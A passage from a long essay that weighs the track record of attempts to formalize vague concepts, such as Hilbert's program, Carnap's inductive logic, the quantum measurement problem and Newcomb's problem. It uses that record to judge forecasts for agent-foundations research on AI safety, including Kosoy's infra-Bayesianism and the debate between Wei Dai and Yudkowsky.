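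Hilbert had never fully defined "finitary", so Gödel at first allowed that some finitary methods might lie outside the systems he had studied. Since about 1934, almost everyone has accepted that those systems contain every method Hilbert's group had counted as finitary. In 1928, the people doing the work would have told a forecaster that they were nearly finished.

A great deal survived the collapse of Hilbert's program. Saul Kripke, in *The Collapse of the Hilbert Program* (2021), credits the program with the notion of a formal system and with proof theory, the mathematical study of proofs. In 1936 Gerhard Gentzen proved that ordinary arithmetic is consistent, using a form of induction too strong to be justified within arithmetic. Zach adds that Gödel found his theorems while trying to prove the consistency of the theory of real numbers, and that Hilbert's school also produced the decision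 problem that Church and Turing solved. Löb's theorem, the obstacle to trusting a smarter successor, also grew out of Gödel's work.

### Carnap's inductive logic and Thom's catastrophes

A logician can tell whether a conclusion follows from its premises without knowing anything else about the world. Rudolf Carnap, who had attended Frege's lectures as a student, thought that one should similarly be able to calculate how strongly a body of evidence supports a hypothesis. He worked on this from the 1940s until his death in 1970.

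He arrived at a family of formulas. Suppose that an urn contains red and white balls, and that 8 of the first 10 draws are red. The probability that the next ball is red is then

(8 + λ/2) / (10 + λ),

where λ is a number that controls how slowly one learns from experience. With λ = 0 the answer is 80%, with λ = 2 it is 75%, and with λ = 10 it is 65%. As λ grows, the answer approaches 50%, which amounts to ignoring the draws. Carnap found no purely logical reason to prefer one value to all the others.

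The philosopher Nelson Goodman found a worse difficulty. Call a thing "grue" if it is green and someone examines it before 2100, or if it is blue and no one does. Every emerald examined so far is both green and grue. If we apply Carnap's formula to "green", we expect emeralds first examined after 2100 to be green. If we apply it to "grue", we expect them to be blue, with equal confidence. The result depends on the vocabulary we use to describe the evidence, and we cannot choose that vocabulary by logic alone.

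Statisticians still use Carnap's formula, choosing λ to suit the problem. Solomonoff studied with Carnap in Chicago and stated his own prediction problem in Carnap's terms, so his theory, one of Kosoy's six successes, is partly an attempt to finish what Carnap started. It also has a milder form of Goodman's difficulty, because the weight it gives to a possible world depends on the choice of programming language, though the weights from any two general-purpose languages differ by at most a fixed factor.

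Catastrophe theory failed in a different way, because its mathematics was correct. The French mathematician René Thom studied systems that settle into a stable state and then jump suddenly to another when conditions change gradually. According to a theorem he popularized in the early 1970s, these jumps typically follow one of only seven patterns if the system always moves toward the lowest nearby point of a smooth landscape and no more than four factors shape that landscape. Christopher Zeeman and others applied the patterns to frightened dogs that suddenly attack, stock market crashes and prison riots. In the late 1970s Raphael Zahler and Hector Sussmann argued that many of these applications relied on unmeasurable quantities and unchecked assumptions. Physicists still use the theorem, for instance to describe the bright lines that sunlight makes on the bottom of a swimming pool, but few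 people now expect it to explain riots. The critic feared a similar outcome for agent foundations.

### How should partial successes be scored?

Specialists disagree about how badly Hilbert's program failed. Many consider it entirely bankrupt, according to *Computational reverse mathematics and foundational analysis* (2018), while Zach credits it with many partial successes. In *Partial Realizations of Hilbert's Program* (1988), Simpson accepted that Gödel had refuted the program as a whole, but asked how much of mathematics one could still justify in the way Hilbert wanted.

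Simpson's answer used a system of Harvey Friedman's that allows some reasoning about infinite objects. One of its axioms is that a tree with infinitely many forks, each splitting at most two ways, must contain an endless path. Friedman proved that whenever his system proves a statement of the form "for every number there is another number such that …", where the rest can be checked by calculation, finitary reasoning can prove it too. The system is also strong enough to prove a good deal of ordinary mathematics, including a basic theorem on the existence of solutions to differential equations and the theorem that a continuous function on a closed, bounded rectangle reaches a maximum. Simpson concluded that "a large and significant part" of mathematical practice meets Hilbert's standard.

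People who agree about every theorem can still disagree about how much a research program achieved. Simpson refused to credit Hilbert's program with Gentzen's proof, which he thought valuable but clearly not finitary, while the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy treats Gentzen's work as the beginning of a revised Hilbert program.

The success rate depends heavily on how success is defined. Kosoy's six theories and the five attempts described here make eleven. If success requires doing roughly what the founders set out to do, her six succeed and the other five fail, for a rate of 55%. A stricter judge might also fail Solomonoff's model, because it leaves the predictor outside the world, and the rate would fall to 45%. If producing mathematics that people still use is enough, only Leibniz's calculus clearly fails, and the rate is 91%.

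The success rate also depends on how we divide the work into attempts. Leibniz inspired Frege, Frege's work led to *Principia*, Hilbert took his formal language from *Principia*, and Hilbert's school posed the question that Turing answered. We can count this as three failures and a success, or as one project that succeeded after about 260 years. If we count it as one project, and also merge Carnap with Solomonoff, seven projects remain and only Thom's failed, which makes the success rate 86%.

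The commenter Villiam argued for something like this merging in an older discussion that the critic quoted under Altair's essay. Villiam said the astronomers who insisted that planets move in circles were wrong, but the people who found the right law were their intellectual heirs, not those of the people who thought planets were too complicated for any simple law. The AI researcher Richard Ngo replied that planetary motion happens to be easy to formalize, and that sociologists who took the same approach to happiness might spend a long time on ever more elegant equations that rest on unjustified simplifications. Ngo has since changed his mind and now thinks people should treat sociology and ethics much more like physics.

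Merging is reasonable for forecasting whether anyone will ever have a mathematical theory of agents, but not for forecasting whether today's researchers will finish one before somebody builds a machine that they need it for. Leibniz's five-year forecast was wrong, even though Turing's work eventually followed.

None of these percentages is a base rate, because the eleven cases are not a random sample. Even the failures are a biased selection. People remember Frege's and Hilbert's because so much came out of them, but few remember John Wilkins and George Dalgarno, who designed universal languages before Leibniz did. A complete count would include many more attempts like theirs, which would lower most of the rates.

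A complete count would also need a rule about how small an attempt can be. Altair replied to the critic that researchers throw away even more work before it becomes a theorem than after. Church first published the λ notation behind λ-definability as part of a new foundation for logic, which his students Kleene and J. Barkley Rosser proved inconsistent in 1935. A sufficiently fine count would include that foundation as a failure just before the success of λ-definability.

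### Are a few successes worth all the failures?

The critic wrote that people who try to do difficult science without close contact with experiments almost universally fail. In the thread under Altair's essay, a commenter called aysja replied with a list of ideas that came largely from thinking, including Einstein's thought experiments about simultaneity, Galileo's concept of velocity at an instant, information theory and Turing machines. The list also included Erwin Schrödinger's prediction, which describes DNA fairly well, that the hereditary material would be an aperiodic crystal, a solid with an orderly structure that does not simply repeat.

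This is another list of successes, so it refutes the claim that such theories always fail but doesn't show how often they fail. But aysja also accepted that there was a selection effect, and replied in part that most experiments fail too, yet nobody concludes that experimental science is hopeless. The critic answered that experiments are supposed to work this way, since their results tell people which theories to discard. A failed experiment may also waste only a few months, whereas Leibniz spent decades on his calculus and died without learning that it could not work.

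The other point was that a success rate doesn't measure how much the successes are worth, and aysja has the stronger argument here. In the pessimistic case of 600 attempts and six successes, if each attempt took one researcher ten years, the total would be 6,000 years of work, or 1,000 for each success. Information theory and the theory of computation were each almost certainly worth more than that, so even a 1% success rate would not have made the attempts foolish.

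So aysja's reply answers the objection that nobody should do this kind of research. It does not answer the objection to Kosoy's forecast, because research can be well worth doing and still have only a 1% chance of success. The calculation also assumes that someone funds all 600 attempts and benefits from the six that succeed. People who rely on one particular theory to make AI safe by a certain date have only one attempt. If the success rate is 1%, that attempt will probably fail, however valuable information theory was.

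### What a list of successes can prove

One success proves that something is possible, however many attempts failed. Kosoy's list therefore shows that people can turn a vague concept into an exact one mainly by thinking about it. This supports much of her argument, since her complaint was that MIRI might have despaired too early. But she also makes a claim about people's track record, which depends on how often they succeed, so she would need to count the failures too.

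The proof of possibility also covers only the concepts on the list. Turing's success in defining a procedure does not show that anyone can define an agent equally well. In 1928, Hilbert could have cited his own excellent record, including the axioms for geometry he published in 1899, but the consistency proof he expected was impossible.

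## What do quantum mechanics and Newcomb's problem show about problems that stay open?

A pessimist about agent foundations can answer Kosoy's list of successes with a list of unsettled questions. The most troubling are those that remain open even though they have been stated in exact mathematics, since people formalize a concept partly to end the confusion about it. Physicists have had the equations of quantum mechanics for a century and still disagree about what the equations describe. Newcomb's problem, a puzzle about two boxes of money, needs only a few lines of arithmetic, but philosophers have disagreed about it since 1969.

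### The measurement problem

Quantum mechanics describes a particle with a wavefunction, which assigns a number called an amplitude to each place where someone might find it. The probability of finding the particle there is the square of the amplitude's size, a relationship called the Born rule. If an electron's amplitude for being in the left half of a container is 0.5, a measurement will find it there 25% of the time.

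Experiments with two slits make it hard to believe that the electron is on one side all along and that the probability only measures our ignorance. Suppose an electron's amplitude for reaching a certain point on a screen is 0.1 through the left slit and −0.1 through the right slit. With only one slit open, 1% of the electrons that get through land at that point. With both open, the amplitudes cancel and no electrons land there. If each electron went through one slit and was unaffected by the other, opening a second slit could not stop electrons from arriving.

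Between measurements, the wavefunction changes deterministically, according to Schrödinger's equation. The equation is also linear, so a combination of two states develops into the same combination of what each state would have become. Suppose an electron on the left makes a detector read "left" and an electron on the right makes it read "right". An electron in a combination of left and right must then put the detector into a combination of both readings. The same applies to a person who looks at the detector, since people also consist of particles.

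But people always see one reading. Textbooks therefore add a collapse rule, under which a measurement makes the wavefunction jump to a single outcome with the probability given by the Born rule. The measurement problem is that Schrödinger's equation and the collapse rule contradict each other if both apply to the same event, and the theory does not specify which events are measurements.

The Copenhagen interpretation, which grew out of the work of Niels Bohr and Werner Heisenberg in the 1920s, keeps both rules. On this view, a particle has no definite position until someone measures it, and the measurement causes the collapse. The experimenter and the equipment belong to the everyday world of classical physics, but nobody has defined where that world begins.

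In 1957, Hugh Everett proposed dropping the collapse rule. On his many-worlds interpretation, the detector really ends up in a combination of both readings, and so does the observer. One copy of the observer sees "left" and another sees "right", each in a separate branch of the wavefunction. The main difficulty is explaining the probabilities. If both outcomes are certain, it is unclear what it means for one to have a 25% chance.

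Louis de Broglie suggested another approach in 1927, and David Bohm revived it in 1952. In the de Broglie–Bohm interpretation, every particle always has a definite position, and the wavefunction guides its motion. The detector gives one reading because its particles are in one arrangement, and the probabilities come from our ignorance of where the particles started. But moving one particle can instantly affect another far away, which is hard to reconcile with special relativity.

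Some physicists prefer to change Schrödinger's equation so that wavefunctions occasionally collapse by themselves. Others take an epistemic view, on which the wavefunction describes only what someone knows.

### What physicists believe

In 2025 *Nature* emailed more than 15,000 researchers whose recent papers involved quantum mechanics and invited people attending a centenary conference. More than 1,100 replied. *What Does Quantum Mechanics Say About Reality?* (Gibney, 2025) reported that 36% favored the Copenhagen interpretation, 17% an epistemic view, 15% many worlds, 7% de Broglie–Bohm and about 4% spontaneous collapse. Only 24% thought their favorite was correct, while others considered it merely adequate or a useful tool. Respondents split 45% to 45% on whether there is a boundary between quantum and classical objects.

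The Copenhagen interpretation leads partly because many of its supporters have little need to think about the question. Almost half of the experimental physicists chose it, compared with only 20% of the respondents who had done research in philosophy or the foundations of quantum theory.

A larger poll had a similar result. Afshordi, Halper and colleagues (2026), in *Big Mysteries Survey*, analyzed 1,675 people's answers to an online questionnaire that the American Physical Society's magazine ran in the summer of 2025. Copenhagen got 35.7%, and many worlds got 11%, less than either "other" or "no opinion". Neither poll used a random sample, but a better sample would be unlikely to reveal a consensus. The dispute doesn't seem to be ending as older researchers retire. According to CERN Courier's *The measurement problem, measured* (2025), researchers at every career stage held a variety of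 views.

### Can AI safety do without an interpretation?

The dispute has not held up engineering. Computer chips and medical scanners depend on quantum mechanics, but their designers can use the Born rule without deciding what a wavefunction is. Renato Renner, a physicist who works on quantum foundations, told Gibney, "We wouldn't have a quantum computer if everyone was like me."

It would be good for AI safety if agent foundations turned out like quantum mechanics, with researchers agreeing on a formalism that engineers could use while philosophers still argued about what an agent ultimately is. Soares and Fallenstein wanted to know exactly what problem a practical system is solving, and a formalism might specify that problem without settling the philosophy.

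But physicists can postpone choosing an interpretation only because the main ones predict practically the same results. Spontaneous collapse is an exception, and *Physicists Can’t Agree on What Quantum Mechanics Says about Reality*, a Scientific American reprint of Gibney's article, reports that 58% of respondents expected experiments to help decide between the viable approaches. Rival theories of rational choice, however, sometimes recommend opposite actions, so an engineer who has to program the choice can't stay neutral between them.

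Kosoy argues that even quantum mechanics needs an interpretation once somebody uses it to make decisions. The Copenhagen interpretation gives the probabilities of what an agent will observe, which is enough for an agent that cares only about its own observations. But people will probably want an AI to care about things it never observes, such as whether people in a distant city are safe. The AI needs probabilities for such outcomes to weigh them, and on a strict reading the Copenhagen interpretation provides none.

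This matters less in practice than in principle. Large objects constantly interact with the air and light around them, which makes interference between their possible states far too small to detect. Because of this effect, called decoherence, an AI can treat the people in the distant city as being in one definite state or another, with ordinary probabilities, without going wrong.

The exceptions resemble a thought experiment by Eugene Wigner, in which a friend measures an electron inside a perfectly sealed laboratory and sees one result. Wigner, standing outside, applies Schrödinger's equation to the whole laboratory and concludes that the friend is in a combination of two states, one for each result. An AI that cared about the friend would get no clear guidance from the Copenhagen interpretation. No one can seal off a human being that well, so for most purposes AI safety could probably manage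 with the quantum formalism alone, but it is much harder to see how it could manage without an answer to Newcomb's problem.

### Newcomb's problem

The philosopher Robert Nozick published Newcomb's problem in 1969 and credited it to the physicist William Newcomb. A player faces a transparent box that holds $1,000 and an opaque box that holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. The player may take both boxes or only the opaque one. A predictor has already studied the player and put the million in the opaque box only if it expected the player to take only that box. The player knows all this.

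Suppose that the predictor is right with probability *p*, whichever choice the player makes. Players who take one box find the million whenever the predictor was right, so on average they win

*p* × $1,000,000.

Players who take both boxes find the million only when the predictor was wrong, but they always get the thousand. On average they win

(1 − *p*) × $1,000,000 + $1,000.

The first amount is larger when 2,000,000 × *p* is more than 1,001,000, or *p* is more than 0.5005, so the predictor only has to be slightly better than a coin toss. If it is right 90% of the time, players who take one box win $900,000 on average and players who take both win $101,000.

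The argument for taking both boxes doesn't depend on *p*. By the time the player chooses, the million is either in the opaque box or not. If it is there, the player gets $1,001,000 by taking both boxes and $1,000,000 by taking one. If it isn't, the player gets $1,000 by taking both and nothing by taking one. Taking both is $1,000 better in either case, so philosophers say that it dominates taking one. A friend who could see into the opaque box would advise the player to take both, whatever the friend saw.

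### Why the arithmetic does not settle it

Both arguments are arithmetically correct, but they use different probabilities. Under evidential decision theory, the player uses the probability that the million is there *given* each choice, which is *p* for one box and 1 − *p* for both. Under causal decision theory, the player counts only what the choice can cause. Let *q* be the player's estimate, before choosing, of the probability that the million is there. Since the choice cannot change the contents, taking one box is worth *q* × $1,000,000 and taking both is worth *q* × $1,000,000 + $1,000. Taking both is therefore worth $1,000 more for every value of *q*. Arithmetic can't settle which formula defines a rational choice.

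Playing the game for real would not settle the dispute, because both sides already agree that people who take one box leave richer when the predictor is good. Those who favor one box think this proves them right, while those who favor two reply that the predictor has chosen to reward irrational behavior and that every winner passed up $1,000 they could have taken.

They can also point to cases where evidential reasoning looks foolish. If smoking were harmless and a gene caused both lung cancer and the desire to smoke, smokers would still die younger on average. Quitting would not help them, because it would not change their genes. Yet simple evidential reasoning seems to recommend quitting, since nonsmokers would live longer.

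So Newcomb's problem has exact numbers but is not well-posed, because people cannot agree on what would count as solving it. Shannon's readers already agreed that a good code gets messages through quickly and with few errors. Philosophers have no similar standard for a good choice, and the dispute over the boxes is largely about what that standard should be.

An engineer designing an AI to face Newcomb's problem has an easier question than the player. If the predictor will inspect the design before filling the boxes, the design affects the prediction. Even causal decision theory then recommends building an AI that takes one box, so the engineer need not decide which theory is right. The theories disagree again if the predictor acted before the engineer started work, for instance by guessing what engineers of this type would build. They also disagree if the AI runs on causal decision theory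 and can rewrite itself. Such an AI has a reason to become a one-boxer for predictions still to be made, but not for earlier ones.

### What philosophers believe

Nozick put Newcomb's problem to friends and students. Almost all of them found the answer obvious, but he wrote that they "seem to divide almost evenly" on what it was, according to Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' *Newcomb's Problem*. After Martin Gardner discussed the problem in a magazine, 652 readers sent in their answers in 1974, and 74% would have taken one box.

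Philosophers lean the other way. *What do philosophers believe?* (Bourget and Chalmers 2014) reports a 2009 survey of the faculty of 99 leading philosophy departments. Bourget and Chalmers repeated the survey in 2020 with a much wider group, and PhilPapers' *Survey Results* gives the overall figures. *2020 PhilPapers Survey Results*, an online commentary, gives separate figures for decision theorists and for a group of departments comparable to those of 2009. The last column of the table covers only people who picked a side.

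| Group | Respondents | One box | Two boxes | Share of two-boxers among those who chose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Magazine readers, 1974 | 652 | 74% | 26% | 26% |
| Leading departments, 2009 | 931 | 21% | 31% | 60% |
| Comparable departments, 2020 | 470 | 28% | 43% | 61% |
| All philosophers surveyed, 2020 | 1,071 | 31% | 39% | 56% |
| Decision theorists, 2020 | 48 | 21% | 73% | 78% |

The 2009 percentages for one-boxing and two-boxing look low because Bourget and Chalmers counted people who skipped the question, while the 2020 figures leave them out. Among philosophers at leading departments who chose one or two boxes, the share of two-boxers hardly changed in eleven years.

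The decision theorists come much closer to agreement, which might suggest that specialists are settling the problem, but the commentary's author called them "astonishingly wrong". Researchers in agent foundations also mostly favor one box, so if the decision theorists are right, much of the field has the wrong answer to one of its central problems. Otherwise, a large majority of specialists can be wrong about a question with exact numbers, and researchers in agent foundations should be less sure of their own majority.

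### Kosoy's reply to the pessimist

Kosoy thinks the interpretation of quantum mechanics has baffled people for a century because they lack a rigorous theory of what the world consists of and how an agent should form beliefs about it. She also thinks technical work on AI alignment needs such a theory. On this view, the puzzles don't count against her, because they stay open for lack of the theory that agent foundations is trying to supply.

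If she is right, the pessimist is wrong to count the puzzles as separate failures. They would all come from the lack of one theory, and finding it might resolve them together. The puzzles would also be useful tests, because someone who proposes a theory of agents can apply it to quantum mechanics and see whether the answers are sensible.

A commenter on her group's work doubted that the theory of agents can come first. The commenter thought that a theory of knowledge depends on what exists, what exists depends on the right interpretation of physics, and the right interpretation depends on a theory of knowledge. If that is correct, researchers would have to work on the theory of agents and the physics together, because they could not finish the theory first and then use it to settle the physics. Success in one would also not be an independent check on the other.

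### How her framework handles predictors

Kosoy explained the framework, called infra-Bayesianism, to Filan in the interview *Infra-Bayesian Physicalism with Vanessa Kosoy*. An ordinary Bayesian agent starts with a list of hypotheses about its surroundings, gives each a probability and updates the probabilities as evidence comes in. The usual guarantees that it will learn well assume that the truth is on the list. Newcomb's problem breaks this assumption. If the predictor works by simulating the agent, the agent can't also contain a complete simulation of the predictor.

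An agent whose hypotheses don't include the truth can fail to learn even the patterns they do cover. Kosoy and Filan discussed an agent that sees one binary digit a day. The digits on even days follow a pattern that is among its hypotheses, but none of its hypotheses covers the digits on odd days. Kosoy said that the agent can fail to learn the even days too, because the odd digits keep distorting the probabilities of its hypotheses.

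An infra-Bayesian agent can leave part of the world unspecified. Each of its hypotheses is a set of probability distributions, and it picks the action with the best expected result in the worst case the set allows. Suppose it knows only that a coin lands heads between 30% and 70% of the time, and it can have either $40 or a ticket that pays $100 on heads. The ticket is worth only $30 in the worst case, so it takes the $40. A Bayesian who averaged the possibilities would value the ticket at $50 and take it. If the true distribution is in the set, the infra-Bayesian rule guarantees an expected result at least as good as the worst case.

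Kosoy and her coauthor Alexander Appel dealt with predictors using what they called the Nirvana trick. When the predictor is perfect, the agent considers two possibilities, a full box and an empty one, and pretends that it will receive an infinite reward if its choice contradicts the prediction. If it takes one box, it gets $1,000,000 when the box is full and the infinite reward when the box is empty, so the worst case is $1,000,000. If it takes both, it gets the infinite reward when the box is full and $1,000 when the box is empty, so the worst case is $1,000. It therefore takes one box, because that choice has the better worst case. The infinite reward is there only to keep combinations that a perfect predictor rules out from counting as the worst case.

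Kosoy described the resulting behavior as "more or less equivalent" to functional decision theory, which grew out of MIRI's research. An agent following that theory chooses as if it were setting the output of its decision procedure everywhere the procedure runs, including inside the predictor, so it takes one box. It would keep smoking in the gene case, because the gene doesn't run the agent's decision procedure.

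A causal decision theorist would not accept this as a solution, because the Nirvana trick deletes the case in which the box is full and the agent takes both, and the dominance argument depends on that case. The framework shows that an agent can follow one general rule for learning and still take one box, which is a real achievement, but it does not prove that taking one box is rational. Kosoy also told Filan that she did not yet have a good solution for cases where several agents can read one another's source code, which AI systems might well face.

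### What it derives about quantum mechanics

Infra-Bayesian physicalism, which Kosoy now calls Formal Computational Realism, extends the framework to embedded agents. An agent outside the world can describe everything in terms of its own inputs, which leads to strange hypotheses. Suppose someone throws a towel over an AI's camera and every pixel goes black. In terms of the AI's inputs, "the laws of physics change whenever all the pixels are black" is almost as simple as "the laws stay the same". A physicist would reject the first hypothesis because nothing in physics makes that camera special.

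Kosoy's agent instead forms hypotheses about the world as a whole. It knows its own source code and works out where in such a world that code would be running and what inputs it would receive. It does this with a mathematical operation called the bridge transform, which takes a description of a physical world and gives the agent's beliefs about which computations take place in that world.

*Interpreting Quantum Mechanics in Infra-Bayesian Physicalism*, to which Kosoy contributed several of the main ideas, applies the operation to a toy model. The agent is a memory tape and a rule for choosing actions, and it interacts with its environment for a limited number of steps. Agent and environment together follow Schrödinger's equation, without collapse. The Born rule gives the probabilities for each measurable quantity. Quantum mechanics gives no joint probabilities for quantities that nobody can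 measure together, such as position and momentum, so the model allows every joint distribution that fits the separate ones. An infra-Bayesian hypothesis can include all of these because it is a set of distributions.

The bridge transform then gives beliefs about which copies of the agent exist and what each has seen. Several copies with different experiences can exist at once, as in the many-worlds interpretation. But not every branch has to contain a copy, and the branches have meaningful probabilities, which were hard to derive in Everett's version.

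The model agrees only loosely with standard quantum mechanics. The paper gives a counterexample to the claim that the two give the same probability that a particular history goes unobserved. However, two bounds do hold. If the Born rule makes an event very unlikely, the model allows a probability close to 1 that no copy of the agent experiences it. If the Born rule makes the event very likely, that probability has to be close to 0. Kosoy concludes from these bounds that, given decoherence, any statistical test an agent could run would confirm the usual probabilities in the long run.

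The results about decisions are similar. The model and the Copenhagen interpretation can give different values for how well a given policy does, even in the long run, because a single early event may affect everything after it. They give the same value for the best achievable long-run result if the agent can always get from any situation to any other, so that no mistake is permanent. This condition is a poor fit for AI safety, which is largely about permanent mistakes.

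The model has odder features too. A copy of the agent may exist at one step even if no later copy continues its history, which the paper compares to branches "disappearing". The model can also put an upper limit on the probability that a given copy is missing, but never on the probability that it exists, because a fuller description of the world could always turn out to include it.

### How good is the test?

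Kosoy called the result a milestone and said she had not been sure it would work. Passing a test is stronger evidence for a theory if the theory could have failed. She also said someone needs to check the result again for a newer version of the framework, and that her group has not fully formalized the claim that different agents form consistent expectations in cases like Wigner's friend.

The model's biggest limitation is that it assumes the Born rule. Critics of the many-worlds interpretation mainly want to know where the probabilities come from, and the model doesn't derive them. It adds an account of what an agent inside the world should expect, and how the agent should choose, if it accepts those probabilities for each measurement separately.

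A commenter also wondered how ordinary probabilities could reproduce interference. Kosoy replied that no theorem forbids this, since the de Broglie–Bohm interpretation already does it. John Bell's theorem of the 1960s rules out only explanations in which every influence is local. She thought the theorem's assumptions did not cover a framework with sets of distributions and coexisting copies, but she did not know whether her framework was local.

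Another commenter argued that the Copenhagen interpretation is consistent if one treats it only as a tool for predicting observations, because Wigner and his friend disagree about when the collapse happened but not about what either of them measures. Kosoy had already accepted that it works for this purpose, so the disagreement is about whether an agent needs more. The same commenter objected that a theory in which only information exists leaves out conscious experience, just as the label on a bottle leaves out the taste of the wine.

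None of this would persuade most physicists that the question is settled. More than 100 respondents to *Nature*'s survey offered interpretations of their own, so proposing another one doesn't close the problem. Kosoy's framework would be much stronger evidence for her view if people accepted it for unrelated reasons, such as its usefulness in building AI, and then found that it also made sense of quantum mechanics.

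### Problems chosen because they are open

The two puzzles show that exact mathematics and many able people are not always enough to produce agreement within a lifetime. They don't show how often agreement fails to appear, because a pessimist picks them for being still open and leaves out the questions that people have answered. Kosoy's list is selective in the opposite way, since it leaves out the failures.

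The distortion can be large. Suppose that people pose one easy problem and one hard problem every year, and that easy problems take 2 years to solve and hard ones take 100. After a century, 2 easy problems and 100 hard ones will be open at any time. About 98% of the open problems will be hard, although only half of all the problems posed were. A forecaster who looked only at open problems would conclude that almost nothing gets solved quickly.

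Part of the dispute about quantum mechanics has been settled, and the open problem that people cite today is what remains. In 1935 Einstein and two colleagues argued that the theory was incomplete and that particles have definite properties before anyone measures them. For almost thirty years this seemed like a matter of taste. Then Bell proved that, if particles have such properties and all influences are local, the results of certain measurements on pairs of particles must stay within a limit that quantum mechanics predicts they will exceed. Experimenters found results beyond the limit, and three of them shared the 2022 Nobel Prize in Physics for this work. They could answer this part of the question because Bell had made it well-posed.

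A problem's age is also a poor measure of how much work people have put into it. After the Second World War, physicists had plenty of money for applications and mostly set aside philosophical questions about quantum mechanics. In the 2020 survey of philosophers, 714 of the 1,785 respondents skipped Newcomb's problem or did not know it well enough to answer, and only 48 of those who did answer were decision theorists. If a few specialists work on a problem part-time for half a century without solving it, that is weak evidence that it cannot be solved. Even fewer people have worked on agent foundations, and for a much shorter time.

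## Are these philosophical problems, and how has philosophy done on such problems?

Philosophers were arguing about what makes a choice good long before Newcomb's problem was posed. *Why Isn't There More Progress in Philosophy?* (2023) opens with John Stuart Mill, who wrote in the nineteenth century that philosophers had disputed the criterion of right and wrong for more than two thousand years and regretted "the little progress" they had made. If agent foundations aims to answer questions of that kind, a forecaster should expect it to take centuries, if it succeeds at all.

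The comparison to philosophy is plausible because a theory of agents needs an account of what makes a decision good and what counts as a reason for a belief. People who want to use the theory to make AI safe also need some account of what is valuable, or at least of whose values the AI should follow. They can state their answers exactly in mathematics, but somebody still has to choose the axioms, and people who disagreed about the question in words can go on disagreeing about the axioms.

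This happened with expected utility theory's axiom that mixing two gambles with the same third one should not change a person's preference between them. In 1952 the French economist Maurice Allais put a pair of choices like the following to Leonard Savage, who was working on his own version of the theory:

- $1 million for certain, or a gamble with an 89% chance of $1 million, a 10% chance of $5 million and a 1% chance of nothing
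- an 11% chance of $1 million, or a 10% chance of $5 million

Many people take the certain million in the first choice and the chance of $5 million in the second. The axiom forbids this combination because the two choices differ only in the other 89% of cases, when the person gets $1 million in the first choice and nothing in the second, whichever option they picked. Savage picked the forbidden combination, decided that he had made a mistake, and changed his answer. Both men understood the mathematics, but Allais thought the mistake was in the axiom.

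### Wei Dai's argument

In 2013 Wei Dai used philosophy's record to question MIRI's plans. The researcher Carl Shulman had suggested that a small team building "friendly AI", then the term for AI that reliably does good, would adopt very high standards of proof and abandon any design it could not show to be safe. In *Outside View(s) and MIRI's FAI Endgame*, Wei Dai asked how the team could meet such standards when philosophers had taken many steps in the right direction but had fully solved almost no significant problem. Wei Dai argued that any design would contain many philosophical assumptions, some unstated, and that a powerful enough AI might make them permanent.

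The more philosophical assumptions a design depends on, the more likely it is that at least one is wrong. Suppose a design depends on ten independent assumptions and the team has a 90% chance of being right about each. The chance that all ten are right is 0.9¹⁰, about 35%. Even at 99% each, the team has roughly a one in ten chance of being wrong about at least one.

Yudkowsky had written that the outside view works better than the inside view when problems have similar causes, optimism is widespread and unforeseen troubles are common. Wei Dai accepted this rule and asked whether anyone thought it did not apply to MIRI.

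### Yudkowsky's reply

Yudkowsky answered that philosophical problems are "ultimately simple" and not hard in the way that predicting a protein's structure is. He expected the true answers to fit on a page or less once people had cleared up their confusion. Wei Dai replied that a short answer can still be very hard to find. Computer scientists have not found the yes-or-no answer to whether P equals NP, meaning whether a computer can quickly solve every problem whose solutions it can quickly check, but they know that a proof would settle it. Wei Dai thought that nobody knew how to justify a philosophical answer in that way, and that people could only gain confidence in one slowly, by trying and failing to find holes in it.

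Yudkowsky believed he had already found the true answers to several such problems, including free will, the nature of truth, and whether a falling tree makes a sound if nobody hears it. Wei Dai agreed only about the last. That dispute can be resolved in a page by pointing out that one person uses "sound" to mean vibrations in the air and the other uses it to mean an experience.

The philosopher David Chalmers examined this kind of solution in *Why Isn't There More Progress in Philosophy?* (2014), a paper with the same title as the essay on Mill. He thinks philosophers often talk past each other, including in much of the debate about free will, but that a real disagreement often remains after they have clarified their terms. A real disagreement seems to remain in Newcomb's problem too. Someone can distinguish two senses of "rational", one for each decision theory, but the player still has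 to decide how many boxes to take.

Yudkowsky also denied that the philosophers' failures were evidence about him. Their ways of thinking and talking seemed completely unlike his own, and those who could not agree about free will seemed "entirely different sorts of creatures". He made an exception for Gary Drescher, a computer scientist who had solved free will the same way he had. Yudkowsky said he would be nervous if Drescher had searched for decades, using Yudkowsky's methods, without finding a test that identifies computations that are certainly not people.

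The philosophers think more like Yudkowsky than this suggests. In the 2009 survey, 59% of them favored compatibilism, the view that people can be free even if the laws of physics determine what they do, and Yudkowsky's answer is close to it. His argument also has a more general weakness. Anyone can escape a bad track record by excluding everyone who thinks differently, but the remaining group may be too small to learn from. Excluding the others is reasonable if one has a better method, but that method then needs its own track record.

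Wei Dai suggested several people who might belong in Yudkowsky's class. They included the inventors of utilitarianism, Bayesian decision theory and Solomonoff induction, none of whom noticed the problems others later found in those ideas. Wei Dai had also independently come up with some of Yudkowsky's ideas about decisions and still had doubts about them. According to Wei Dai, even Drescher was not convinced that their shared approach to decisions was right and was looking for alternatives.

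Two of these theories are on Kosoy's list of successes, since Bayesian decision theory is expected utility theory with probabilities that the agent updates on evidence. Kosoy counts them as successes because they made vague concepts exact, while Wei Dai sees them as ideas that looked very good but turned out to be incomplete. They agree about the mathematics, but Kosoy can treat a gap as a topic for further research, whereas Wei Dai worries that a team will build an AI before anyone has noticed the gap.

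### When is a problem solved?

Wei Dai's main fear was that Yudkowsky would solve the philosophical problems "incorrectly while thinking" he had solved them correctly. The possibility that MIRI would fail and waste its donors' money was a lesser worry. Yudkowsky used to say that he had solved metaethics, the study of what moral claims mean and whether they can be true. Wei Dai had found the solution unsatisfying and had written several posts explaining why.

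A team with a convincing wrong answer will go ahead, whereas it could stop if it knew it had failed. Hilbert had such an answer in 1928, when he thought his group had proved number theory consistent, but von Neumann soon corrected him with a counterexample. If Hilbert had made a similar mistake about what people ought to value, a counterexample would have had less force, because he could have rejected the intuition behind it.

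A commenter in *Outside View(s) and MIRI's FAI Endgame* objected that this depends on the threshold for calling a problem solved. In the commenter's view, people still have important confusions about free will and truth, but they have also resolved major issues, and anyone still arguing about the resolved issues will have trouble noticing the remaining confusions. The commenter complained that philosophers tend to ignore available insights. Another commenter replied that the threshold should be high because the question is ultimately whether a particular AI design is safe.

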